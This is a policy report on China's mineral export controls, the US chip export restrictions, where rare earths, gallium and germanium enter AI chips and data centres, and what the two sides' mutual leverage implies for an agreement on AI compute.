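# China's export controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium as leverage against chip restrictions, and what they mean for an agreement on AI compute

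## What can China and the United States each withhold from the other?

China and the United States each supply goods that the other's industries need and cannot soon buy elsewhere. American firms and a few in allied countries control the design and manufacture of the most advanced computer chips, including those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Chinese firms refine most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets, and produce nearly all of its gallium, a metal used in specialised semiconductors. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Since 2023 the Chinese government has put gallium, germanium, rare earths and magnets under export licensing. It has paused some of its harshest measures until January 2027, including a ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States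 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026) and a wider set of rare-earth rules (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

### AI chips and the firms behind them

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once, and training and running a modern AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and the chips and data centres together are usually called compute. The American company Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026).

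Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories. Its engineers use specialised design software, a market in which two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, have almost no competition. The most advanced processors come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, which prints circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines that project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch firm ASML has a near monopoly on machines that can produce it. ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. The memory chips that sit beside the processor come mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) trace this chain in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*. They argue that firms specialised as factories became more expensive and chips harder to make, until only one or two firms remained at some steps. They cite assessments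 that China is probably five to ten years from making its own equivalents of the design software or the extreme ultraviolet machines.

China buys between a third and a half of the world's semiconductors, depending on the measure. It also packages and tests a large share of finished chips and makes many of the older types used in cars and appliances.

The United States began by restricting individual Chinese companies. It briefly cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and then targeted Huawei, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025). On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed broader controls on exports to China of advanced computing items and chipmaking equipment, which Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists as still in force. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment.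 Every modern chip depends at some stage on American software or tools, so the rule can apply to chips made in Taiwan. The department tightened the controls in December 2024. In September 2025 it added the Affiliates Rule, which covered firms at least half owned by companies already on its lists, but suspended it in November under a truce with China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported no sales by late February. The latest rule has been in effect since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*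 (2026). It requires licences for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American buyers.

### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to be worth mining are uncommon. Permanent magnets account for around 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The main type of magnet combines neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium to help the magnet keep its strength when hot. Both are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than the rest. The United States imports all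 the heavy rare earths it uses, about 100 tonnes in 2025, and its terbium came entirely from China between 2021 and 2024, according to the US Geological Survey data sheet *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026).

Turning rare earth ore into magnets takes several industrial steps. A mine crushes the rock and concentrates the minerals that contain rare earths. A refinery then separates the rare earths into oxides of individual elements. Separation is the hard part, because the elements are so chemically similar that no single reaction cleanly isolates one of them. Other plants turn the oxide into metal and the metal into an alloy powder, which magnet makers form into magnets. The ore often contains thorium and uranium as well, so the early steps leave radioactive waste.

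Rare earths are easier to mine than to refine. In 2022 US mines produced 42,500 tonnes of rare earths in concentrate, while US plants produced only 95 tonnes of refined compounds and metals. The country exported 45,900 tonnes of ores and compounds that year and bought rare earths back in refined form. By 2025 refined output had grown to 8,900 tonnes, but net imports still covered 67% of American consumption of compounds and metals. *Rare Earths* (Johnston 2026), the source of these figures, also gives Brazil's reserves as 11 million tonnes, a quarter of China's. Brazil mined about 2,000 tonnes in 2025, compared with 270,000 in China.

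China's position in magnets also comes from the industry it has built rather than from geology. Its share of the world's production of sintered magnets (made by pressing powder and then heating it) rose from around half in 2005 to 94% by 2024. Over that period it accumulated factories, skilled labour, equipment suppliers and a large home market, all of which a rival would have to build more or less together.

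Gallium and germanium pose a different difficulty, because hardly anyone mines them for their own sake. Refiners recover gallium mostly while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and a tonne of bauxite holds only about 50 grams of it. Germanium comes from zinc ores and some coal. A higher gallium price does little to raise supply quickly, because aluminium producers set their output by the demand for aluminium, and many have never installed the equipment to extract gallium. Gallium is used in compound semiconductors for radio equipment, lasers and light-emitting diodes. The largest American uses of germanium are optical fibre and infrared lenses.

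The United States uses very little gallium. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, reports that it consumed 19,000 kilograms in 2025, roughly one lorryload, and imported gallium metal worth about $15 million. It has produced no primary gallium since 1987. Tolcin, in *Germanium*, names China as the leading germanium producer but gives no world share, because most producers do not publish their output. The figure of about 60% that circulates for China's share therefore deserves some caution.

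The most recent estimates of China's position at each step are these:

| Material and step | China's share of world output | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare earths, mining | 69% | 2025 | Johnston |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Rare earths, refining | 85% | 2025 | IEA |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |
| Gallium, primary low-purity | 99% | 2025 | Schnebele |
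| Germanium | Largest producer, no reliable share | 2025 | Tolcin |

China's share of rare earth refining is lower than the 90% that most commentary repeats. That number was right until recently, as the IEA put China's 2024 share for magnet rare earths at 91%. New American projects and higher Malaysian output then reduced the share, as the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026) explains. China's share of magnet production is even larger than its share of refining, and magnets are now the tighter constraint.

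### What makes a chokepoint

A government needs more than a large market share to have leverage. Fishman, a sanctions scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, reserves the word chokepoint for a market that meets three conditions: one country, or a group of close allies, has a near monopoly; buyers can find no substitute in the short term; and the country in control can hurt its target badly while doing little damage to itself. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, uses the term more loosely, for any concentrated point that a wider system has to pass through, although he too warns against applying it to every bottleneck. Fishman's definition is more useful for judging threats because it considers how much a country would hurt itself by carrying them out.

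His example of a false chokepoint is the medical mask. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China curbed exports, American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, so China's market share did not give it lasting leverage.

Refined rare earths are much harder to replace quickly than masks. A typical mining project takes nine years to reach production, and even the US Treasury Secretary's optimistic forecast was that the country would need two years to break China's hold on the supply chain. Fishman compares what each side could lose. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while US Geological Survey researchers estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium would cut US output by 2.2%, or more than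 $600 billion. The US figure is an estimate for a hypothetical shortage, and I would not rely on its exact size. The Chinese figure probably understates China's potential loss, since it counts only one year's sales and leaves out later sales lost when customers switch suppliers for good. Even with generous corrections to both figures, the United States would lose far more than China.

Gallium meets the market-share condition more fully than any other material here, and Schnebele notes that many defence applications have no effective substitute for it. However, plants outside China have an estimated capacity of about 120,000 kilograms a year, several times what the United States uses. Most of that capacity is idle, and restarting it would take money and time, but the knowledge to do so exists. Germanium is the doubtful case. Between 2021 and 2024 the United States bought 41% of its imported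 germanium metal from China and most of the rest from Belgium and Germany, but those two countries are among the main buyers of Chinese germanium, so they may not be independent alternatives.

On the American side, Nvidia's market share satisfies the monopoly condition, but it is harder to judge how well China could substitute other chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share would not show that their chips are as good as Nvidia's, because buyers with no access to Nvidia's best products may settle for something worse. Chinese companies have also used advanced chips in data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a gap the November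 rule is meant to close. American leverage is stronger further up the supply chain, in design software and lithography machines, where China has no near-term equivalent.

Using that hold costs the United States more than rare-earth controls cost China, because American chip designers lose sales in a very large market that helps to pay for their next products. It also takes more cooperation. The lithography machines are Dutch and the leading factories are Taiwanese, so Washington has to persuade allies or compel their firms through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. China's refineries are mostly at home, and its customs officers can stop a shipment at the border. However, China's controls affect a much wider range of manufacturers, with the defence industry the most exposed. As Natalucci and Rebucci point out, they do not directly affect the firms at the centre of America's technological lead.

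### Two claims about an agreement on compute

A compute regime would be an agreement between states to limit, count or monitor the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. It would need a way to verify compliance and a penalty for violations. People disagree about whether the leverage China and the United States hold over each other makes such an agreement more or less likely.

The hopeful claim starts from mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can do the other serious economic harm. Natalucci and Rebucci compare this to nuclear deterrence, arguing that the weaker party needs only the ability to do enough harm to make an attack unattractive, not an equal arsenal. They point to the autumn of 2025, when both governments suspended their newest restrictions but left the legal framework in place. Their subject is trade and technology in general, but extended to compute, the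 argument would be that if each government can hurt the other, each has a reason to negotiate and already holds a penalty it could use against cheating.

The opposing view is that such leverage weakens with use, and that both countries will develop alternative supplies. *Rocks vs. Chips* predicts what the Carnegie Endowment calls a shift towards "parallel and competing trade and technology networks". If each country had its own supply of chips and materials, neither could do much to limit the other's compute by withholding exports, and each would know less about what the other was building.

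These claims conflict less than they appear to, because they may describe different years. Natalucci and Rebucci expect the vulnerability to last several years, not indefinitely, and accept that both governments are working to escape it. Much therefore depends on whether negotiators could put a lasting agreement in place before the dependence fades. Fishman describes the American controls as a strategy of attrition, meant to hold back China's technology rather than change its government's behaviour. If that is right, chips are awkward to bargain with, because relaxing the controls in exchange for a Chinese concession would give up part of the lead they were supposed to protect.

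## What did China restrict, and what is in force now?

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) introduced most of its current mineral controls between July 2023 and October 2025. It started with gallium and germanium and ended by claiming authority over magnets that foreign companies make in their own countries. Most of the measures require exporters to apply to MOFCOM for a licence. Outright bans are rarer, and the ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States has been suspended since November 2025.

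### From two metals to seven rare earths

MOFCOM and the customs administration announced on 3 July 2023 that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences, and the rule took effect on 1 August. Deloitte, in *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023), counted eight gallium and six germanium items. According to the IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control*, the list includes not only raw metal but also gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which are semiconductors, and the germanium substrates on which manufacturers grow crystal layers.

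China extended its controls to graphite, used in lithium-ion batteries, in October 2023. In December 2023 MOFCOM banned exports of the machinery for making rare-earth magnets, and in September 2024 China added controls on antimony, used in ammunition and night-vision goggles. The Carnegie Endowment, which sets out this sequence, thinks outsiders paid too little attention to the machinery ban. It compares the ban to the American-backed limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, since both keep a rival from building its own industry. The early licensing rules did not stop exports, although some importers had trouble getting licences. In Carnegie's view, Chinese officials used the licences for "mapping", to learn where the metals went and how much a cut would affect the industries that bought them.

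MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) imposed the first outright ban on mineral sales to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The legal status of its two clauses now differs. Clause I prohibits exports of any dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. Under clause II, which also covers civilian buyers, MOFCOM will not "in principle" permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States, and it checks graphite buyers more strictly. The words "in principle" allow officials to make exceptions to clause II, while clause I allows none.

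In Notice 46, China also threatens legal action against anyone, including people outside China, who passes on Chinese-origin goods to an American buyer in breach of the two clauses. For example, a Belgian trader who bought Chinese germanium and resold it to an American lens maker while clause II was in effect would have risked an investigation.

On 4 February 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for particular products of five more metals: tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. Carnegie's paper at one point groups these controls with the outright bans, but a table by the law firm Pillsbury lists them as an ordinary licence requirement that applies to all destinations.

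Next, on 4 April 2025, MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) required export licences for seven rare earths with immediate effect: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The controls cover oxides and other compounds, metals, alloys, and sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers. For samarium, terbium and dysprosium, they also cover magnets.

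Neodymium is not on the April list, so a neodymium magnet needs a licence under this rule only if it contains terbium or dysprosium, as heat-resistant ones do. MOFCOM narrowed the rule further in its published answers to exporters. Pillsbury reports that electronic components and products made by further processing magnets do not need a licence under Announcement 18. A Chinese company must therefore apply to export a bare dysprosium magnet but not an electronic device containing one.

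The April list corresponds to 97 customs codes, according to *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), from the Japanese trade site Asiatopro. The codes are only a guide, so the true scope may be wider. Exporters have to state on the customs form whether their goods are on the list. If a customs officer doubts the answer, the shipment waits until the question is settled.

The largest expansion came on 9 October 2025, when MOFCOM published six notices. The table lists all the measures in order, with the current status of each.

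| Date | What the measure covers | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Licence | Not suspended |
| October 2023 | Graphite | Licence | Not suspended |
| December 2023 | Machinery for making rare-earth magnets | Ban | Not suspended |
| September 2024 | Antimony | Licence | Not suspended |
| 3 December 2024 | All dual-use items for US military users or purposes (Notice 46, clause I) | Ban | In force |
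| 3 December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite (Notice 46, clause II) | Refusal in principle; checks | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| 4 February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum, indium | Licence | In force |
| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths, with some magnets and sputtering targets | Licence | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths; equipment, technology, batteries and superhard materials; some foreign-made magnets and targets | Licence | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

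### The law behind the licences

MOFCOM takes its powers from the *Export Control Law of China (2020)*, passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and in force since 1 December 2020. Before that, according to Carnegie, China's export controls mostly covered weapons and related technology, and China usually put economic pressure on other countries through undeclared limits on imports.

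The law allows officials to put an item on a control list, after which every exporter needs a licence for it. They can also impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted goods. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, they can ban sales of a listed item to a particular country or company. Two other articles matter for the dispute with Washington. Article 44 makes foreign organisations liable if they break the rules and endanger China's security. Article 48 gives China a legal basis for countermeasures against a country that has harmed it by "abusing export control measures".

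The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) sets out the working details. It replaced four older sets of rules on 1 December 2024, two days before Notice 46, and provides for two main kinds of licence. A single-item licence covers one shipment of one product to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments to one or more named users for up to three years, but only exporters with an established compliance system, a record of such sales and fairly stable customers can apply.

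A Chinese magnet maker with a German customer would have to send MOFCOM the contract, a technical description or test report for the magnets, and documents certifying who will use them and for what. MOFCOM can also ask for papers issued or certified by the German government. The customer has to promise not to change the use or pass the magnets to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission. After the sale, the exporter reports on shipping, arrival, installation and use, and keeps its records for at least five years. From many such files, MOFCOM can build a fairly detailed picture of other countries' supply chains.

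MOFCOM must decide within 45 working days (about nine weeks) of accepting an application, but the time officials spend seeking expert opinions or inspecting the exporter or end user does not count towards the limit. The limit also does not apply to exports important enough to need approval from the State Council or the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The 2020 law requires officials to weigh "national security and interest" in every case, a phrase broad enough to support almost any refusal. An exporter can ask for an administrative review, but its outcome is final.

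Buyers who do not cooperate with checks can be placed on a watch list. Their suppliers then lose access to general licences and must submit a risk assessment with each application, with no deadline for a decision. A stricter control list covers buyers who break their promises or whom officials consider a security threat. Chinese exporters need special permission to sell them the controlled goods. In February 2026 MOFCOM added 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, to the watch list because it could not verify end users and uses, according to a summary accompanying Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

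Article 38 bears directly on any future agreement that relies on inspection. It requires Chinese citizens and companies to report any request from a foreign government for a visit or on-site inspection related to export controls, and bars them from accepting without MOFCOM's consent. Breaking this rule can cost a company up to 3 million yuan, roughly $440,000. MOFCOM therefore has a veto over such inspections in China, though it expects to check on foreign end users itself. For example, the United States could not use its own export rules to inspect a Chinese data centre unless MOFCOM agreed.

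### The October 2025 package

Four of the six October notices, numbers 55 to 58, added goods to the licensing list. They cover superhard materials, rare-earth processing equipment and chemicals, five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), and certain lithium batteries and graphite materials. They were due to take effect on 8 November 2025.

Notice 62 required licences for technology used in rare-earth mining, refining, magnet making and recycling, and for help with building or repairing production lines. Its definition of an export was unusually wide. Pillsbury says it included giving the technology to a foreigner inside China, whether through a patent licence, a joint research project, a teaching post or a job. Even an uncontrolled product would have needed a licence if the exporter knew it would contribute substantially to a rare-earth plant abroad. The law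 firm Squire Patton Boggs adds that Chinese citizens could not have given such plants substantial help without permission. Lawyers disagree on when Notice 62 took effect. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* gives 9 October, while Pillsbury gives 8 November.

Notice 61 was the most ambitious because it applied to sales between two foreign countries. The clauses below follow the English translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). "Foreign" here means anywhere outside mainland China, so it includes Taiwan and Hong Kong.

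**Clause 1: which goods need a licence.** The clause has three parts, and a product needs to meet only one of them.

Part (a), the 0.1% rule, applies to listed magnets and sputtering targets made outside China, and to parts and modules containing the magnets. If Chinese rare earths from a separate list of 13 materials make up 0.1% or more of a product's value, the maker needs MOFCOM's permission to export it to any country other than China.

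Suppose a factory in Vietnam builds a motor module containing $0.60 worth of the listed Chinese materials and sells it to Germany for $500. The materials make up 0.60 ÷ 500, or 0.12%, of the module's value, so the factory needs a licence. If the German buyer installs the module in a $5,000 robot and exports the robot to Canada, the share falls to 0.012%, well under the threshold, and the buyer needs no licence. If the buyer instead sends the module to Canada as a spare part at the same price, the share is still 0.12% and the buyer needs a licence. The rule therefore most affects makers of magnets and small components, because their products contain little else of value.

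The sum mostly covers the value of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, along with samarium, scandium and yttrium. It excludes neodymium, which is not among the 13 materials.

Part (b) concerns technology. In CSET's English translation, the words "originally produced in China" describe the rare earths, but Jones Day, in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), and the other law firms take the clause to mean technology from China. A plant that processed Australian ore with Chinese methods would need a licence only on the law firms' reading. That reading fits better with Article 49 of the 2024 regulation, which gives MOFCOM power over foreign goods made with Chinese technology. It would also have given MOFCOM leverage over some of the foreign refineries meant to replace Chinese ones, whatever ore they used.

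Part (c) covers listed goods made in China and then resold from one foreign country to another. It took effect on 9 October 2025, and parts (a) and (b) were due to follow on 1 December.

Under clauses 2 and 3, MOFCOM would in principle reject any application to supply a foreign military user or a company on its control list or watch list, including subsidiaries and branches in which a listed company held 50% or more. The watch-list rule was tougher than the 2024 regulation, which still lets a company on that list receive goods if its supplier submits a risk assessment. MOFCOM would also refuse exports for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use, or "improving potential military capabilities".

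**Clause 4: chips and AI.** Some uses would get a case-by-case review, with no presumption either way:

- research on, or production of, logic chips at 14 nanometres or below
- the same for memory chips with 256 layers or more
- making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for those chips
- research and development of AI with potential military uses

Logic chips do the calculating. "14 nanometres" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers, so the clause covers today's leading AI processors. The newsletter Geopolitechs points out that the wording closely follows the American controls on chips for China.

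Clause 4 would have made supply to the most advanced chip factories depend on individual decisions in Beijing, although case-by-case review is milder than a presumption of refusal and does not by itself stop a shipment. A Japanese company using Chinese terbium in a sputtering target, for example, could have needed MOFCOM's approval to send the target to a factory in Taiwan. MOFCOM would also have learned from the application which factory was buying the target and for what use.

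Under the remaining clauses, exporters sending goods for medical emergencies or disaster relief could notify MOFCOM by email within 10 working days instead of getting a licence. All other exporters had to give the next buyer a declaration stating the share of Chinese rare earths in the product and that resale might need a licence.

### Did the rule cover finished chips?

The annex to Notice 61 does not name a finished logic chip. It lists samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, and "parts, components, and modules" containing either kind. It then lists sputtering targets made from seven rare earths and certain of their alloys. (CSET's version includes a yttrium-cobalt target where the law firms, and MOFCOM's own English text of the April announcement, have yttrium-zirconium.)

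The section on magnets also covers products that contain them, but the section on targets has no such provision. Chipmakers use up a target while depositing films, and only a thin layer of the metal stays on the chip. As the rules are worded, the target needs a licence but the chip does not. A cooling fan or disk drive with a dysprosium magnet may well need a licence as a component containing a listed magnet.

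CSET's introduction to its translation describes the controls more broadly, as applying to semiconductor and AI-related devices made abroad if they contain the listed magnet or target materials. The model declaration attached to the notice gives this reading some support. It includes a warning to buyers that the notice also covers any independently usable item that is made from controlled material and has more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value, and the warning is not limited to items in the annex. The annex seems the better guide because clause 1 refers to it directly, but a cautious company would have had reason to ask MOFCOM first.

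Other parts of the text are just as uncertain:

- Squire Patton Boggs could not tell whether "export" included a sale between two companies in the same foreign country.
- The same firm thinks that clause 4 reached every item under Chinese export control. Jones Day limits it to the goods in clause 1, which is the more natural reading of a notice about rare earths.
- AI research with "potential military uses" gets an individual review under clause 4, yet work that could improve military capabilities faces refusal under clause 3. Much AI research could fit both descriptions.

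MOFCOM never had to settle these points through actual decisions on foreign-made goods, because it suspended the notice first.

### How Notice 61 compares with the American rules

MOFCOM borrowed much of the design from US export controls. Under the de minimis rule in the US Export Administration Regulations, a foreign product falls under US export law when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. That share is usually 25%, which is 250 times the Chinese threshold. Mayer Brown, in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), called the Chinese threshold notably low. It has to be low to cover many products, because the rare earths in a finished component are often worth so little that a 25% threshold would have excluded nearly every motor.

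Part (b) of clause 1 resembles the American Foreign Direct Product Rule but mentions only technology, while the American rule also covers goods made with US equipment. But Article 49 also allows MOFCOM to control foreign goods made with other Chinese dual-use items, so a later notice could add goods made on Chinese machines without a change to the regulation.

China's 50% ownership test came ten days after the American Affiliates Rule, and Jones Day considers it a direct response. The Chinese test is narrower in one respect, because it does not formally cover subsidiaries of companies on China's separate Unreliable Entity List.

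Mayer Brown also criticises the Chinese controls for covering ordinary commercial goods regardless of their relevance to national security. MOFCOM's spokesperson, in remarks carried by the metals news service SMM, defended such controls as common international practice and described the range of goods as limited. Both have a point, because the annex is short but one of its lines covers every part or module containing a listed magnet, which could include a very large number of products.

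The two systems differ most in enforcement. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes Notice 61 as the first use of extraterritorial jurisdiction in China's export controls. Notice 46 had already threatened foreigners who resold Chinese goods, but it did not require them to apply for licences. Eight months before Notice 61, Carnegie doubted that China could soon match American experience in policing companies abroad. Chinese customs officers never see a motor shipped from Vietnam to Germany, and nobody can tell by looking at a magnet where its dysprosium came from, so MOFCOM would have relied largely on declarations passed between companies. Its main sanction would have been to put an offender on the control list and cut off its Chinese supplies, which would have been a serious threat only while the company still needed them.

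### The position in December 2026

MOFCOM suspended all six October notices on 7 November 2025, through an order that Asiatopro identifies as Announcement 70. The 0.1% rule and the technology rule therefore never took effect. The rule on reselling Chinese-made goods between foreign countries had applied for about four weeks. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, but MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027 the day before it ran out. Makhana Mornings notes in *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) that the extension repeals none of the six notices. Without another extension, the notices would return on 11 January, and the 0.1% rule would presumably apply at once because its original start date has passed.

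The ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States has a separate timetable. MOFCOM suspended clause II of Notice 46 in November 2025, and the current extension runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). The suspension lifts the near-automatic refusal of American buyers, but the licensing rules of 2023 and 2024 remain in force. Chinese suppliers still have to apply for a licence and tell MOFCOM who the American customer is.

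Clause I also remains in force, as Global Times confirms, and it covers every dual-use item. A Chinese company may get a licence to sell dysprosium magnets to an American carmaker, but it may not sell them to an American missile maker for military use.

Neither suspension has covered the April 2025 licensing requirements. Exporters of dysprosium and terbium still need approval case by case (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Japan also faces a measure on dual-use goods, which MOFCOM introduced on 6 January 2026 and which was still in force in September. In October 2026, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong offered to keep helping rare-earth licences for Europe through, and asked European governments in return to help resolve important licence cases involving Chinese entities (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export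 licenses*, 2026).

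## Where do these materials enter chips and data centres, and how hard are they to replace?

An AI processor contains almost none of the materials in this dispute. The machines that make processors depend on them more, for heat-resistant magnets and coatings that survive corrosive gas. Much of the electrical and optical equipment in a data centre also depends on them. A cutoff would affect chip production mainly by disrupting the supply of spare parts and new machinery.

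### Inside the processor

Chipmakers build a processor on a wafer of silicon and wire it mostly with copper. Of these materials, germanium has the clearest place in the finished circuit. Engineers grow an alloy of silicon and germanium at the ends of some transistors, where it squeezes the neighbouring silicon and lets current flow faster. In the newest designs, the gate that switches the current wraps all the way round the silicon. Factories create that shape by stacking alternate layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etching the alloy away. The germanium arrives as germane, a gas made from germanium compounds.

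These transistors need very little germanium. A layer of pure germanium 100 nanometres thick, more than a real chip needs, would weigh about 0.04 grams on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. A factory processing 100,000 wafers a month would deposit about 45 kilograms a year, and would need 450 kilograms if nine-tenths of the gas passed through the machine unused. The United States imported about 24,000 kilograms of germanium as metal and dioxide in 2025, according to Tolcin. Silicon-germanium has no easy replacement in these transistors, but a chipmaker that needs so little can outbid almost any other buyer.

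Leading AI processors do not use gallium as a semiconductor, and rare earths have only a marginal role in them. Rare earths that do enter a chip usually come from a sputtering target, a piece of metal that ions strike to knock atoms onto the wafer. The usual targets for processors are copper, tantalum, titanium and cobalt, none of which is a rare earth. The rare earth gadolinium is used in magnetic films for data storage and sensors but has no established role in ordinary logic chips. Tungsten, which China placed under export licensing in February 2025, matters more to processors than any rare earth because chipmakers use it to connect transistors to the wiring above them.

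Among chips, scandium matters more for phones than for AI processors. Manufacturers add it to aluminium nitride, a material that vibrates when a voltage is applied, to make filters that pick out one radio band. *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (The Nation (Thailand), 2026) quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that leading American chipmakers need scandium for parts in "essentially every 5G smartphone and base station". The same article says scandium is also vital for advanced chip packaging, which would make it more relevant to AI hardware. Johnston (2026), in *Scandium*, puts world consumption at only 60 tonnes of oxide in 2025 and lists electronics among the minor uses.

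Memory chips may be more exposed than logic chips. TrendForce reported in October 2025 that Samsung had recently bought Chinese target material for flash memory with about 300 layers. Press reports at the time warned that one of Samsung's memory products could be delayed by one to two quarters.

### Inside the machines that make chips

Yttrium matters most in plasma etching. An etching machine turns gases containing fluorine or chlorine into a plasma, a cloud of charged and highly reactive particles, which eats away the exposed parts of a wafer. The plasma also attacks the chamber walls, and flakes from them can ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore line the chamber with yttrium oxide or yttrium fluoride, which resist fluorine plasma well, as Geopolitechs explains. The lining still wears, so factories regularly remove chamber parts for cleaning, recoating or replacement, and they need a steady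 supply of yttrium.

Chipmaking probably does not need much yttrium. The United States used about 300 tonnes in 2025, mostly in ceramics and phosphors, while the world's mines produced between 10,000 and 15,000 tonnes (Johnston, 2026, *Yttrium*). It is unclear how much of that goes into chip tools. Chip factories compete for yttrium oxide with makers of jet engines and gas turbines, who use it in coatings that protect metal from extreme heat. Aluminium oxide can also line an etching chamber, but it wears faster and sheds more particles, which makes it a poor choice for the most advanced chips.

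Magnets last much longer than coatings. In a lithography machine, motors made of coils and rare-earth magnets move the stage that holds each wafer. The stage has to accelerate hard, stop and settle to within a few nanometres, several times a second. The magnets need dysprosium or terbium because the coils give off heat and expose them to opposing magnetic fields. Geopolitechs also lists dysprosium magnets in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon, and samarium-cobalt magnets in some other tools. Vacuum pumps and the robots that carry wafers between chambers contain magnets too.

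A magnet usually lasts as long as the machine it is in, so a magnet shortage hurts toolmakers before chipmakers. In an interview with Schneider and Ottinger (2025), *EMERGENCY POD*, the historian Chris Miller argued that existing factories would not stop without new magnets, but that building tools for expansion might become more complicated. ASML sold only 327 lithography systems in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, but each contains parts that only one supplier makes, and one missing part can delay a machine.

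### Around the chip

Data centres use gallium in power supplies and optical links. A power supply switches current on and off quickly to turn the grid's high-voltage alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use. Gallium nitride switches faster than silicon and wastes less energy as heat. Designers can replace it with silicon, or with silicon carbide in some stages, if they accept bulkier or less efficient equipment.

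Gallium arsenide lasers send data over short optical fibres between servers. Schnebele notes that indium phosphide lasers can replace them at some wavelengths, but indium is also on China's licensing list. Integrated circuits of all kinds accounted for 73% of US gallium use in 2025, and lasers, light-emitting diodes and similar devices accounted for 26%.

Makers of optical fibre add germanium dioxide to the glass core so that it bends light more than the surrounding glass, which keeps the signal inside. They can instead make the core from pure silica and add fluorine to the outer glass, although a factory would need time to switch. Fibre already in the ground keeps working, so a shortage would affect new data centres. Germanium's other large use, in lenses for thermal cameras, has little to do with compute.

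The optical links use rare earths as well. Lasers often need an isolator, which lets light through in only one direction so that reflections don't disturb the laser. Many isolators contain garnet crystals made with bismuth, iron and a rare earth such as terbium or gadolinium. Manufacturers also add small amounts of dysprosium, yttrium or holmium to the ceramic in the circuit boards' capacitors, which smooth the power supply to the processor. Miller points out that many server components still come from China, including cables, resistors and capacitors. A Chinese ban on finished capacitors could do more immediate harm than a ban on the dysprosium in them.

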